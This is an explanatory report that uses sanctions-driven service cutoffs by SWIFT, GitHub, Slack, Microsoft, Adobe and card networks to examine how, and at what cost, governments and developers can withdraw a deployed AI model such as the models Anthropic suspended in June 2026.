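# What sudden sanctions-driven service cutoffs teach about withdrawing deployed AI

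## What a service cutoff is, and what it means to withdraw an AI model

There is little direct experience to show whether a developer or government can withdraw a widely used AI model that turns out to be dangerous, or what would be lost by doing so. There is much more experience with service cutoffs, in which a provider ends a user's access to a digital or financial service with little or no notice. Over the past decade, providers have cut banks off from payment messaging and a whole country off from its design software, usually to comply with sanctions. In June 2026, a US export-control order led the AI developer Anthropic to switch off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer worldwide.

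Withdrawing an AI model means ending access to it, for any reason, after people have started using it. Developers routinely withdraw older models on dates they announce in advance, and they call this retirement. The withdrawals that matter for safety are the unplanned ones, which follow a fault or an order and which users learn about afterwards.

### Sanctions, export controls and procurement bans

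Governments can bring about a cutoff through several legal means that are easily confused. Sanctions apply to a person or a place, export controls to an item, and procurement bans to the government's own purchasing.

Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named people, firms, sectors or countries, meant to pressure or isolate them. In the United States, most come from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Some of its programmes freeze the property of people and companies on a list of thousands of names, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), while others ban nearly all trade with a country such as Cuba or North Korea. A freeze can also cover an unlisted company if listed persons own at least half of it. The bans bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the country, and US companies, including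 their foreign branches. The Treasury can also use "secondary" sanctions against foreigners elsewhere, for example by shutting a foreign bank that deals with a listed person out of its accounts at American banks.

European Union sanctions need a unanimous vote of the member states in the Council of the EU. They bind EU nationals anywhere, companies incorporated in a member state and anyone within the EU, according to the Council's *How the EU adopts and reviews sanctions*. They usually take effect on the day of the vote. A provider that wants to keep serving a sanctioned customer needs a licence, which is government permission to do something the rules otherwise forbid. A licence can be general, covering everyone who meets its terms, or specific, covering one applicant.

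An export control limits who may receive a good, a piece of software or a technology, whether or not the recipient is under sanctions. The American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. With some exceptions, they cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin "wherever located", according to the Bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A foreign trader who resells an American chip to a third country can therefore breach the rules without ever having dealt with an American. A seller needs a licence for a covered item only where another provision requires one, and the Bureau can create such a requirement for a single company by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*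 describes these "is informed" letters as a fairly regular tool against semiconductor sales to China. They take effect at once, with no public consultation.

A procurement ban is narrower than either. The government refuses to buy from a supplier and tells its contractors not to use that supplier's products in government work. One US statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, which are used for purposes such as intelligence, weapons and military command. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. A separate statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more generally. It also allows the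 department to direct contractors to exclude the supplier from their subcontracts, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* notes. Neither statute stops a contractor from using the supplier's products in the rest of its business.

These measures do not amount to a product recall. They do not cover an American using a dangerous model at home for private purposes, because she is not on a sanctions list, is not a foreign recipient, and is not working on a government contract. To take a model off the market for everyone, a government has to act indirectly, by making it too difficult for the provider to keep serving only the people it may lawfully serve.

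### When access at home counts as an export

Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose an engineer from Brazil, in Texas on a work visa, opens a set of controlled chip designs at her desk. In law, her employer has exported them to Brazil, and it needed a licence if sending them there would have required one. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. Whether it covers someone therefore depends on their immigration status, which few online services have reason to ask about.

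How well the rule fits an AI model depends on the meaning of "release", which is disputed. The regulations define it as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or as exchanging either in speech or writing. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends a prompt and receives a reply, but doesn't see the program's code or the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch", and cites the Bureau's 2016 explanation that merely potential access to a technology does not reveal it.

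The government would most likely respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival on the replies. It could argue that if enough use lets a competitor extract the model's abilities, then perhaps use is a kind of release. The essay's reply seems strong. Engineers can, with great labour, work back from a program's object code (the form a computer runs) to its source code, yet the deemed export rule still excludes object code.

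In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) suggests another way to reach the same result. A model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for making something like a cyberweapon. This avoids the problem over "release", because the user plainly receives the answer. But it is a much stronger argument for controlling those answers than for controlling the whole model, unless the provider's filters are too weak to block them.

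Sanctions law can reach cloud services more easily than export controls can, because it can cover services directly. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. At the start of 2026, the Commerce Department's position was that providing cloud computing is not an export. That January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to change this (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, 2026).

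### How a model reaches its users

A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls or contracts for, and users reach it over a network. Some log in to the provider's own website, but many more use the model indirectly, through other software. For example, when a lawyer asks the assistant in her firm's document software to summarise a contract, the software adds its own instructions and sends the request through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The request may go to the model's developer or to a cloud company that resells access. A server runs the model and returns the answer along the same path, while the model's weights stay on the server.

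Someone at each link in this chain can stop access. The developer can disable the model for everyone or close particular accounts. A cloud reseller can drop the model from its catalogue, the software company can send its requests to a different model, and the law firm can block the assistant on its own network. A stop near the top cuts off everyone further down, whether or not they were the target. The developer can see that a request came from a software company's account but has little means of telling that a Canadian typed it. Companies lower down know their users better, and the law firm at least knows whom it employs, but a stop there leaves every other path to the model open.

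Organisations also often do not know where their systems use a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, advising companies after the June order, warned that sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents can contain calls to a model, and that some integrations automatically adopt a developer's newest model. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends searching through model names, aliases and fallback settings, and checking whether any intermediary is still passing requests along.

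The data centre is another link in the supply chain, above the developer. Since November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that sells large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that overseas data centres with such customers must also identify their end users. For models, the rule loosened the law, at least on paper, by deleting the entry for model weights from the list of controlled items. That entry dated from January 2025, and Commerce had said since May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out both changes.

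Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them without the developer's servers or consent. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot disable or count the copies people have already made. Some control remains because large models need expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight ones through a hosting company, which can stop offering them. A determined user can still move to another host or buy the hardware.

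The law can do little about open weights either. The export regulations exclude published software and information, which seems to cover weights posted publicly. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself. But the control fits best while the weights are still on the developer's servers, where the only foreigners it would affect are the developer's own staff. Once the weights are out, whether through publication or theft, the control can prevent little, and a hosted model whose weights leak becomes, for practical purposes, an open-weight model.

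### What "reversible" can mean

Anthropic objected to the June order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which used the phrase "recalling a commercial model". The natural comparison with car recalls is a little misleading. A carmaker gets the vehicle back and replaces the faulty part, but the provider of a hosted model never handed the model over, so it has nothing to get back. Users keep the answers they have already received.

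When people call a deployment reversible, they may be making any of three claims. These are working distinctions, not legal terms.

One claim is that somebody can stop access to the model. Whether that is true depends on who holds the weights and who runs the servers. It is generally true for hosted models but not for open-weight ones.

A separate claim is that somebody can restore access after a cutoff. For that, the provider must have kept the weights and the computing capacity, any legal bar must be gone, and users must still want to come back. Whether access can be restored matters for safety as well as commercially. A developer that can bring a model back next week, with its customers still waiting, can reasonably withdraw it on thin evidence, because a false alarm would interrupt service for only a few days. If the customers will have left for good, the developer has a reason to wait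 for proof.

The most demanding claim is that somebody can undo the effects of the deployment. Suppose an attacker uses a hosted model to find a flaw in a widely used program. The developer notices, closes the account within minutes, takes the model down, repairs its safeguards and restores service the following week. Although the cutoff and restoration worked as intended, the attacker still knows about the flaw. Only the program's maintainers can remove it, by patching the program, and they could do that whether or not the model was withdrawn. The deployment's benefits also persist after withdrawal, such as bug fixes the model made.

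A deployment is reversible, in the full sense, to the extent that ending access returns the world to its state before release. This requires an off switch, but an off switch is far from enough. Using it also affects people and systems that had come to rely on the model, and restoring access does not automatically undo those effects.

### Why look at sanctions

Sanctions cases are useful evidence about withdrawing AI models because providers cut off paying customers who depended on them, often within days of a legal change, and the cutoffs are documented in court filings, company statements and press reports. Safety withdrawals of widely used models are rare, and forced ones are rarer. The research firm Gartner said the June order was the first time a government had blocked an AI model customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).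 In a narrower precedent, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT in Italy for about a month in 2023 after the data protection authority ordered limits on its handling of personal data. Sanctions cases are also few, and Christakis (2025) stresses in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, a survey of such episodes, that suspensions of core digital services remain exceptional. The comparison is imperfect because sanctions target users and a safety withdrawal targets the product, but the practical work of shutting off a service people rely on is much the same.

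The financial cases include SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, which suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018. In 2022, Amsterdam Trade Bank's own banks and technology suppliers boycotted it after the US and Britain sanctioned its Russian parent. Adobe announced in October 2019 that it would shut off its creative and document services throughout Venezuela to comply with a US executive order. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, restricted users in Iran. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and office software at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company, days after the EU sanctioned it. In March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, imposing a procurement ban on a company whose model, Claude, was already in use on classified military networks. In June 2026, a government order led to the worldwide suspension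 of two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

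## How a legal order becomes a cutoff, and why it often reaches too far

A government usually imposes sanctions by publishing a rule or adding a name to a list, and leaves the provider to cut off service. The provider's lawyers decide what the rule forbids, its engineers work out which accounts fall under it, and someone disables those accounts. Users who think the provider has made a mistake can appeal, and the provider can apply for a licence or wait for the law to change. Errors occur at each of these steps, and most of them cut off too many people.

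### Why the lawyers advise caution

Overcompliance means cutting off more people or services than the law requires, to avoid the risk of a breach. In *Sanctions Overcompliance*, the legal scholar Verdier (2023) describes several forms. If US rules forbid an American bank to hold one kind of account for a Russian bank, it may drop the customer altogether. It may also drop an unsanctioned company because one of its shareholders is sanctioned. A European bank may obey American sanctions that do not bind it.

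Some of this caution comes from questions that have no clear answer. Verdier imagines a US manufacturer that co-owns a machine factory in Russia. The factory is a Russian company, so it can go on selling to sanctioned Russian customers, but its chief executive is American and may not take part in those sales. She could leave them to a colleague, but several of her senior colleagues are American too, and the Treasury might not believe that the head of the company had nothing to do with its contracts. Several US companies facing such questions left Russia entirely.

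The threat of large fines also gives companies a reason to cut off too many people rather than too few, since cutting off too many usually loses them only a little business. According to the book chapter *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex* (2025), US agencies collected more than $15 billion in penalties from financial institutions in the years before the Iran nuclear deal, including $8.9 billion from the French bank BNP Paribas. Verdier concludes that overcompliance is a rational response to uncertainty, and adds that governments have their own reasons for leaving the rules vague, since a precise boundary can help people evade the sanctions.

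Alena Douhan, the UN's special rapporteur on sanctions, takes a much harsher view. She argues that frightened companies become unaccountable enforcers who extend sanctions past their legal limits, according to Opinio Juris' *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026). According to the essay, UN principles on business and human rights also oblige companies to assess how their blocking affects civilians.

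These positions conflict less than they seem to, because decisions that are prudent for each company can add up to an embargo that no government chose. Something like this seems to have happened in Cuba. Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi (2024), in *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States*, found more than 500 web domains that refused visitors from Cuba, including 142 of the 2,000 most popular on the internet. The US government has permitted free online services there since 2010 and widened the permission in 2015. Some of the blocking is understandable, since a bank's website mainly gives access to accounts that sanctions law regulates heavily. But the list also includes bioRxiv, a free archive of biology papers, and the researchers think sanctions could never apply to it.

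Vague rules may explain part of this overreach. The permission for online courses covers content "at the undergraduate level or below", but the rules don't define that level. A company that teaches programming can hire a lawyer to interpret the phrase, or it can block Cuba, which takes an administrator a few minutes. Nearly 90% of the blocking sites gave Cuban visitors no reason. These visitors see an error message and can't tell whether the website, the Cuban government or a bad connection is responsible.

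### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Overcompliance is harder to judge when a company operates under several legal systems. On 18 July 2025, the EU put the Indian refiner Nayara Energy on its Russia sanctions list, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. The listing froze Nayara's assets in the EU and barred anyone bound by EU law from giving it funds or "economic resources". Under European Commission guidance, as Christakis points out, services can count as economic resources, so a subscription to office software might fall under the ban.

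Microsoft stopped serving Nayara a few days later, apparently on Tuesday 22 July, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams messaging accounts. Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, for replacement email. Staff could then email one another again, but Rediff could not retrieve the old messages and files on Microsoft's cloud, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

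On 28 July, Nayara announced that it had petitioned the Delhi High Court for an interim injunction. It complained that Microsoft had cut off its services without notice or consultation, and that neither US nor Indian law required the cutoff, according to The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing*. The court issued notice that day. Microsoft restored everything on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing and about eight days after the cutoff began, and the court closed the case. Nayara then declared its data fully intact and said there had been "no disruption to business continuity", according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with what it had told the court two days earlier, that its employees could not reach the email and company data they needed for daily work.

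Nayara did have worse problems than email. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* explains that the company cut output at its refinery because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it was running out of places to store fuel. The sanctions caused those losses, so they shouldn't be counted as harm from the software cutoff.

Nayara based its argument on US and Indian law but left out EU sanctions law, which mattered most. EU sanctions bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries and staff, and if any of them helped to run the service for Indian customers, continuing it might have put them in breach. Christakis suggests that a multinational with staff and systems in many countries can find it cleanest to suspend service everywhere and work out the details afterwards. He found no public evidence that the EU ordered either the cutoff or the restoration,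 and nobody has published a licence. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU. Still, the quick reversal suggests that the full suspension was broader than necessary. If Microsoft could lawfully serve Nayara on 30 July, it could probably have done so on 22 July as well, unless the EU gave it private permission in between.

### The prosecutor's email

Sometimes outsiders cannot establish whether a cutoff took place. In 2025 a US executive order imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email and that the sanctions were hampering the court's work. Microsoft acknowledged an issue but denied shutting anything off, saying it had "at no point" ceased or suspended services to the court.

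Both statements could be literally true if Khan lost his own account while the court kept its service, but that is a guess, and Christakis treats the facts as contested. The case is therefore weak evidence that a US president can switch off a European institution, although European politicians have often cited it that way. It is better evidence that outsiders can learn little about a cutoff when only the provider and the customer have the records.

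### Finding the users

Once a company has decided whom it must cut off, it has to find them among its users. On 19 December 2018, the workplace messaging company Slack updated its system for applying location information to comply with US sanctions. Soon afterwards, people in Canada, Finland, Belgium and the United States found their accounts had stopped working. Some had only visited Iran, and one woman said she had lost her account over a legal trip to Cuba many years before. A doctoral student in Canada believed Slack had singled him out for his ethnicity, according to SiliconANGLE's *US sanctions prompt Slack to close accounts* (2018).

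Slack denied this. It said in *An apology and an update* (2018) that it held no information about nationality or ethnicity and worked mainly from IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Relying on IP addresses probably caused the error, because an old login from Tehran is weak evidence that someone lives there. Slack apologised within two days and restored most of the accounts it had closed by mistake, but it declined to tell the Associated Press how many people it had affected.

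Slack also said that from then on it would block connections from embargoed countries and leave accounts alone. This method still cuts off travellers who live elsewhere, but they regain access when they leave the embargoed country, without having to convince a support desk of where they live.

GitHub, the code-sharing site, faced the same problem in July 2019, when it restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea. It looks at payment history as well as IP addresses, and says it does not use nationality or ethnicity. It also restricts an organisation's account if the key people or the membership show "sufficient ties" to a sanctioned place, a test that relies heavily on the judgment of whoever applies it. Location data gives some indication of where people live but almost none of their citizenship, which Anthropic would have needed to know about its users in June 2026.

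### What the block takes away

These users lost their private GitHub repositories, where developers keep code they do not want to publish, but they could still use and contribute to public ones, according to GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019). The company contrasted this with the "blanket approach" of providers that block a sanctioned country entirely.

Under its published policy, which it still applies in Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, GitHub cuts off private repositories, private code snippets and all paid services, including paid computing time, the marketplace and developer sponsorships. Users can still access public repositories, public snippets, the websites attached to public projects and a free allowance of computing time, but only for personal communication, not for business. GitHub turns the public repositories of organisations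 that had been paying customers into read-only archives, while organisations on free accounts can keep working in theirs.

In the first days, GitHub blocked more than this policy suggests. Shahin Sorkh, an engineering student and developer in Iran, had published a widely read post about working there on a GitHub-hosted site. The page disappeared on 25 July 2019, according to IASGE's *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*. GitHub now permits public sites of that kind, so it has either relaxed its rule or blocked too much at the start.

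Users could not prepare, either. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Blocks Iran, Syria and Crimea-Based Users* (2019) reports that GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said the company did not believe US law allowed it to warn them in advance. GitHub also did not think it could let them download or delete their private code afterwards. Individuals with free accounts could regain access only by making the repository public, which GitHub's policy warns they cannot reverse, so a developer with a client's private code had to either leave it inaccessible or publish it.

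A block can also hurt people whom nobody meant to target. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, GitHub suspended some Russian accounts. The lead maintainer of Quick and Nimble, two projects popular with developers for Apple devices, had just spent a week reviewing and merging pull requests (changes proposed by contributors) before releasing a new version of Quick. When he started writing the release notes, he found that some of the pull requests had disappeared, along with every comment and bug report from one contributor. GitHub had not warned him.

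*In War and Peace* (Kula, 2022) takes this story from the maintainer's own blog post, so it describes one man's experience and doesn't show how many projects lost material. GitHub later told him it had restored the records. The 2019 restriction had left public contributions in place, but the 2022 suspension removed the suspended user's whole history, including the parts that other people's projects relied on. Sanctions law does not obviously require erasing a bug report from a stranger's project, and the damage probably came from how GitHub had built its suspension tool.

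### Appeals

GitHub's appeal figures give some idea of how often sanctions restrictions are applied to the wrong people. In 2020, GitHub received appeals from 2,500 users restricted because of sanctions. It approved 2,122 of the appeals, about 85%, and refused 316, according to its *2020 Transparency Report* (2021). In 2022, it approved 603 of 763 appeals, about 79%, according to the text of its *2022 Transparency Report*.

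The approval rate for appeals is not the error rate of the whole system. Some successful appeals came from travellers who had since left the sanctioned region, so GitHub may have been right to restrict them at the time. People in Iran who know they have no case are also unlikely to appeal, which raises the approval rate. On the other hand, the figures leave out everyone who had a good case but gave up or opened an account elsewhere. They do show that GitHub could lawfully serve most of the people who appealed. An appeals process is a good way to restore their accounts, but it works only after the harm has begun and requires users to prove the mistake.

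### Licences and wind-down periods

Appeals help people the restriction never legally covered. For everyone else, access returns when the government issues a licence or changes the law. On 5 January 2021, a little over 17 months after its users in Iran were restricted, GitHub announced that it had obtained a licence for the country covering "all services for individuals and organizations, private and public, free and paid". Telangana Today's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021) quotes Friedman as writing that the company had made its case to the government "over the course of two years", so the effort probably began before the July 2019 restrictions did. Few companies would spend that long seeking permission to serve a country that brings in little money.

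GitHub's specific licence did not cover other companies. A general licence avoids this problem. OFAC describes its general licences as "self-executing", which means that a company can go ahead without asking if it decides its activity qualifies. In September 2022, the US government expanded a general licence for internet services in Iran, and GitHub (2022) welcomed it as a way for other platforms to follow its example. However, each company must still decide for itself whether it qualifies, and it bears the risk if it misreads the terms.

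A licence can come quickly when the government is willing. Adobe announced in October 2019 that it would shut down its service in Venezuela. Within weeks, after talks with the US government, it had a licence and restored the service. Christakis calls this a "suspend-first, license-later" pattern. The government evidently had no great objection to the service, but Adobe learned this only after it had announced the cutoff.

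Governments can prevent some of this disruption by allowing a wind-down period, a fixed time in which existing dealings may continue so that users can leave in an orderly way. They often do this with a general licence that has an expiry date. A wind-down period that lasted through the talks would have let Adobe's customers keep working until the company got its licence. On GitHub, even a few days would have let developers copy their private code.

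This remedy does not carry over easily to a dangerous AI model. Sanctions are meant to pressure a government or company, and letting people in Caracas edit photos for another month does little to weaken that pressure. But if a regulator withdraws a model because people are using it to attack computer systems, another month of access would let those attacks continue. A safety order could sensibly allow a narrower wind-down, in which users may retrieve their files and past conversations but may not send the model anything new.

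### Restrictions that outlast the law

Companies often keep a restriction after the government has relaxed the rule behind it. Kristoff, Resing and colleagues (2024), in *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media*, say that firms do this "regularly", citing work by the legal scholar Emmanuel Breen, and their own measurements include a small example. The EU had banned several Russian state broadcasters, and Germany's regulator listed websites for internet providers to block. The regulator later took two sites off the list because their owners had removed the banned content, but some German providers kept blocking them for a few months. The delay may more likely reflect ordinary slowness in updating a list than fear of penalties, because Austrian providers were also months late in starting to block certain sites.

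In Syria, some cutoffs lasted for months after the US Treasury issued a general licence on 23 May 2025 that let technology companies serve Syrians. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the licence but warned that big technology firms had been slow to respond to earlier relief. GitHub lifted its restrictions around the start of September. Apple's services returned the same month, after a new export rule took effect, according to The New Arab's *Apple products, App Store return to Syria amid US sanctions easing* (2025). Fedora, a free operating system that volunteers help to build, took longer. A contributor asked its council to reconsider on 1 September, and months of discussion followed. Once the project agreed, opening the firewall "took seconds", as Fedora Magazine's *Mrhbaan Syria! Fedora now available in Syria* reports. MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft Store Partially Reopens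 to Users in Syria* (2026) reports that Microsoft's published terms for Microsoft 365, its office software, still excluded residents of Syria in September 2026, more than 15 months after the general licence.

Not all of that delay was overcompliance. The May licence covered the Treasury's sanctions, but the Commerce Department's export controls were separate, and the government relaxed them later and only in part. That autumn, the law firm Goodwin was still warning clients in *Syria Sanctions Subside; Software, Cloud Service, and Other Export Concerns Remain* (2025) that specific limits applied to software and cloud services. A company that waited until September was arguably reading the law correctly. A restriction that remained a year after competitors had returned is harder to explain, unless the product contains something the export rules still control.

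Staying away can also turn out to be the right decision. In May 2016, after the nuclear deal with Iran had lifted many US sanctions, Secretary of State John Kerry met major European banks to encourage them to do business there. Few did, according to *A Private-Sector Perspective on the Sanctions–Industrial Complex*. Some had signed settlements with US agencies that forbade them to take on new high-risk business, and many companies still thought Iran too risky because the primary US sanctions, which bind Americans directly, remained in force. Two years later the United States left the deal and reimposed the sanctions it had lifted, and the banks that had stayed away had no new Iranian business to unwind.

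## What happened when payment networks cut off banks and countries

Payment cutoffs are easier to measure than most other cutoffs because central banks record every payment they settle. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian ones in 2022. Visa and Mastercard cut off some Russian cardholders in 2014 and all of them in 2022. In April 2022, a solvent Dutch bank with Russian owners went bankrupt because other companies stopped dealing with it. The damage ranged from a ruined holiday to the end of a business, depending mostly on whether the people affected had an alternative.

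### What SWIFT and the card networks do

SWIFT carries messages between banks. It is not a bank, holds no funds and settles no payments (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023, *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*). Suppose an importer in Moscow owes a Dutch flower grower €50,000. The importer's bank keeps euros in an account at a larger bank in Frankfurt, its correspondent bank. It sends the Frankfurt bank a SWIFT message telling it to pay the grower's bank €50,000 from that account. SWIFT's part ends when the message arrives. The Frankfurt bank then checks the message, reduces the Moscow bank's balance and makes the payment through the euro area's own settlement system, which at the time was TARGET2.

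SWIFT gives banks a secure line and a common message format. Before SWIFT, banks used telex, which carried free text, and a single cross-border payment could take more than ten messages. By 2021, SWIFT linked over 11,000 banks and carried an average of 42 million messages a day (Stamegna and Boehm, 2022, *Russia’s war on Ukraine*, a briefing for the European Parliament). A disconnected bank can still send instructions by secure fax, but someone at the other end has to read them, check that they are genuine and type them in.

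An asset freeze stops the same payment at a different point. If the EU freezes the Moscow bank's assets, the bank's message can still reach Frankfurt, but the Frankfurt bank is not allowed to move the €50,000. If SWIFT disconnects the Moscow bank and nobody freezes its assets, the Frankfurt bank may lawfully pay but doesn't receive the usual instruction to do so.

A card network also carries messages between banks. When a customer taps a card in a shop, the shop's bank sends a request through the network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses it within a second or two. The network also works out later how much each bank owes the others, and the banks settle up. Without the network, the shop can't find out whether the customer's bank will pay, so the terminal declines the card even if the account has plenty of money. It therefore matters a great deal to a national government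 where the computers that process these requests are and whose orders their operator follows.

### Iran's banks in 2012

On Thursday 15 March 2012, SWIFT announced that it would disconnect the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list at 16:00 GMT that Saturday. In the announcement, its chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" (SWIFT, 2012). DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) reported that the cutoff covered about 30 banks. As a Belgian company, SWIFT had to obey an EU ban on providing messaging services to the sanctioned banks. The ban did not apply to other Iranian banks.

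The disconnection lasted almost four years. In January 2016, after the nuclear deal, the EU took many of the banks off its list and SWIFT reconnected them. In November 2018, with US sanctions back in force, SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again. SWIFT says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and follows EU law, but it cites no EU rule for the 2018 suspension, only the "stability and integrity of the wider global financial system". In the 2000s, human rights groups asked SWIFT to remove banks belonging to Myanmar's military rulers, and it refused because no EU law required it, according to Cipriani and colleagues. The most likely reason SWIFT acted differently in 2018 is that the United States was threatening to punish companies that kept serving the Iranian banks.

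Nobody has a good estimate of what the 2012 disconnection did on its own, because the EU imposed an oil embargo on Iran in the same year and the United States was tightening its own sanctions on Iranian oil and banking. Economists have mostly measured the combined effect of sanctions. Laudati and Pesaran (2021), in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage*, built a daily index of how much six leading newspapers wrote about sanctions on Iran, and used it to estimate their effect between 1989 and 2020. Iran's economy grew by about 3% a year over that period, and they think it could have grown by 4% to 5% without sanctions. They also found that the economy adjusted fairly quickly to each new round, partly by exporting more non-oil goods and by trading more with China and Iran's neighbours.

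*Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes* (2026) compares Iran since the mid-2000s with an estimate of how it would have developed without sanctions and isolation. Trade as a share of the economy averaged about 22% lower than in that estimate and did not recover. The period begins years before SWIFT cut anyone off, so the disconnection can explain only an unknown part of this loss.

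### Russia's banks in 2022

The Russian case allows a better measurement, because the EU did not treat all the banks alike. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022), published on 2 March, banned messaging services to seven named banks and to any Russian company they owned more than half of. The ban took effect on 12 March, which gave ten days' notice. The EU left out Sberbank, Russia's largest lender, and Gazprombank because both handled payments for Russian oil and gas, which European countries were still buying. It added Sberbank and two other banks in June.

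Three economists, two of them at Germany's central bank, studied the banks' euro payments in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024). They used confidential daily records of payments to and from every Russian bank account identifiable in TARGET2, and compared sanctioned banks with unsanctioned Russian ones before and after each measure. This comparison removes effects common to all Russian banks, such as the general shock of the war. After SWIFT disconnected a bank, euro payments to and from it fell by 99.9%.

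Two other results in the same study weaken the case that disconnection was decisive, and one is the effect of asset freezes. The EU froze the assets of three of the seven banks on 23 February, before SWIFT cut them off, and those of the other four on 8 April, nearly four weeks after they lost SWIFT. Rosselkhozbank, a state-owned farm lender, lost SWIFT in June and had still not had its assets frozen when the study's data ended in March 2023. Because the dates differ, the economists could estimate the effect of each measure separately. Their coefficients imply that a freeze by itself cut payments by about 99%. When they repeated the analysis on pairs of accounts, the freeze had slightly more effect on outgoing payments than disconnection did. Drott and colleagues conclude that exclusion from SWIFT had the largest effect, but it exceeded the effect of a freeze by only about one percentage point.

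The other result is that the seven banks' payments had already fallen by about 99% between the announcement and 12 March, while SWIFT was still delivering their messages. A European bank that received an instruction from VTB, one of the four that the EU had not yet frozen, could often have carried it out lawfully under EU rules. Either almost none did, or almost no instructions came. US Trade Monitor's *EU Imposes Measure to Remove 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT Network* (2022) points out that all seven banks were already on some Western asset-freeze list, and a European bank with business in New York had good reason to worry about the American one. Because payments collapsed before the banks lost SWIFT messaging, that loss can't have caused the collapse. Banks had decided to stop dealing with these customers, and the disconnection mainly made that decision harder to reverse.

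The study covers only euro payments through one system, so Russia did not necessarily lose 99% of its foreign payments. The Bundesbank's *Lower TARGET2 payment flows due to EU sanctions against Russia* (2023) notes that the banks that were cut off could still use the Chinese payment system CIPS or secure fax lines. Companies could also move their business to Russian banks that were still connected. Drott and colleagues found little sign that the sanctions spilled over to those banks, whose euro payments mostly kept pace with those of banks in nearby countries, although banks in China, Turkey and the Baltic states did better.

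Russia's central bank started developing its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, when Western governments were threatening to exclude Russia from SWIFT over the annexation of Crimea, according to IESE Insight. By March 2022 it had around 400 users and operated within Russia, Stamegna and Boehm report. SPFS could replace SWIFT for payments between Russian banks, but it was useless for the importer's €50,000 payment unless the bank in Frankfurt also joined, which a German bank had no wish to do. Cipriani and colleagues found that other countries' alternatives had also been adopted at home but not yet across borders.

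### Why Russian cards kept working at home

In March 2014, the United States sanctioned Bank Rossiya and several businessmen close to Vladimir Putin, including the brothers who owned another bank, SMP. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing both banks' cards almost immediately, with no useful warning to cardholders. They restored service to SMP within days because the United States had sanctioned the brothers and not the bank, then cut it off again in April when the United States sanctioned the bank itself. Customers' cards stopped working even in local shops, because a purchase in Moscow with a Moscow bank's card usually went through the networks' computers abroad, so a US order could stop it.

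The number of people affected was small, but the Russian government now knew that the same thing could happen to everyone. In May 2014 it passed a law to set up a national card processor, NSPK, which the central bank owns. The law also pressed Visa and Mastercard to send their domestic Russian transactions through NSPK, and by mid-2015 both had done so. Banks issued the first cards under Russia's own brand, Mir, that December. Few people had a reason to want one, since Visa and Mastercard worked both in Russia and abroad, so the government required state employees and pensioners to receive their money on Mir cards and larger shops to accept them. By the end of 2021, Russian banks had issued more than 100 million Mir cards, and Mir accounted for about a quarter of domestic card payments.

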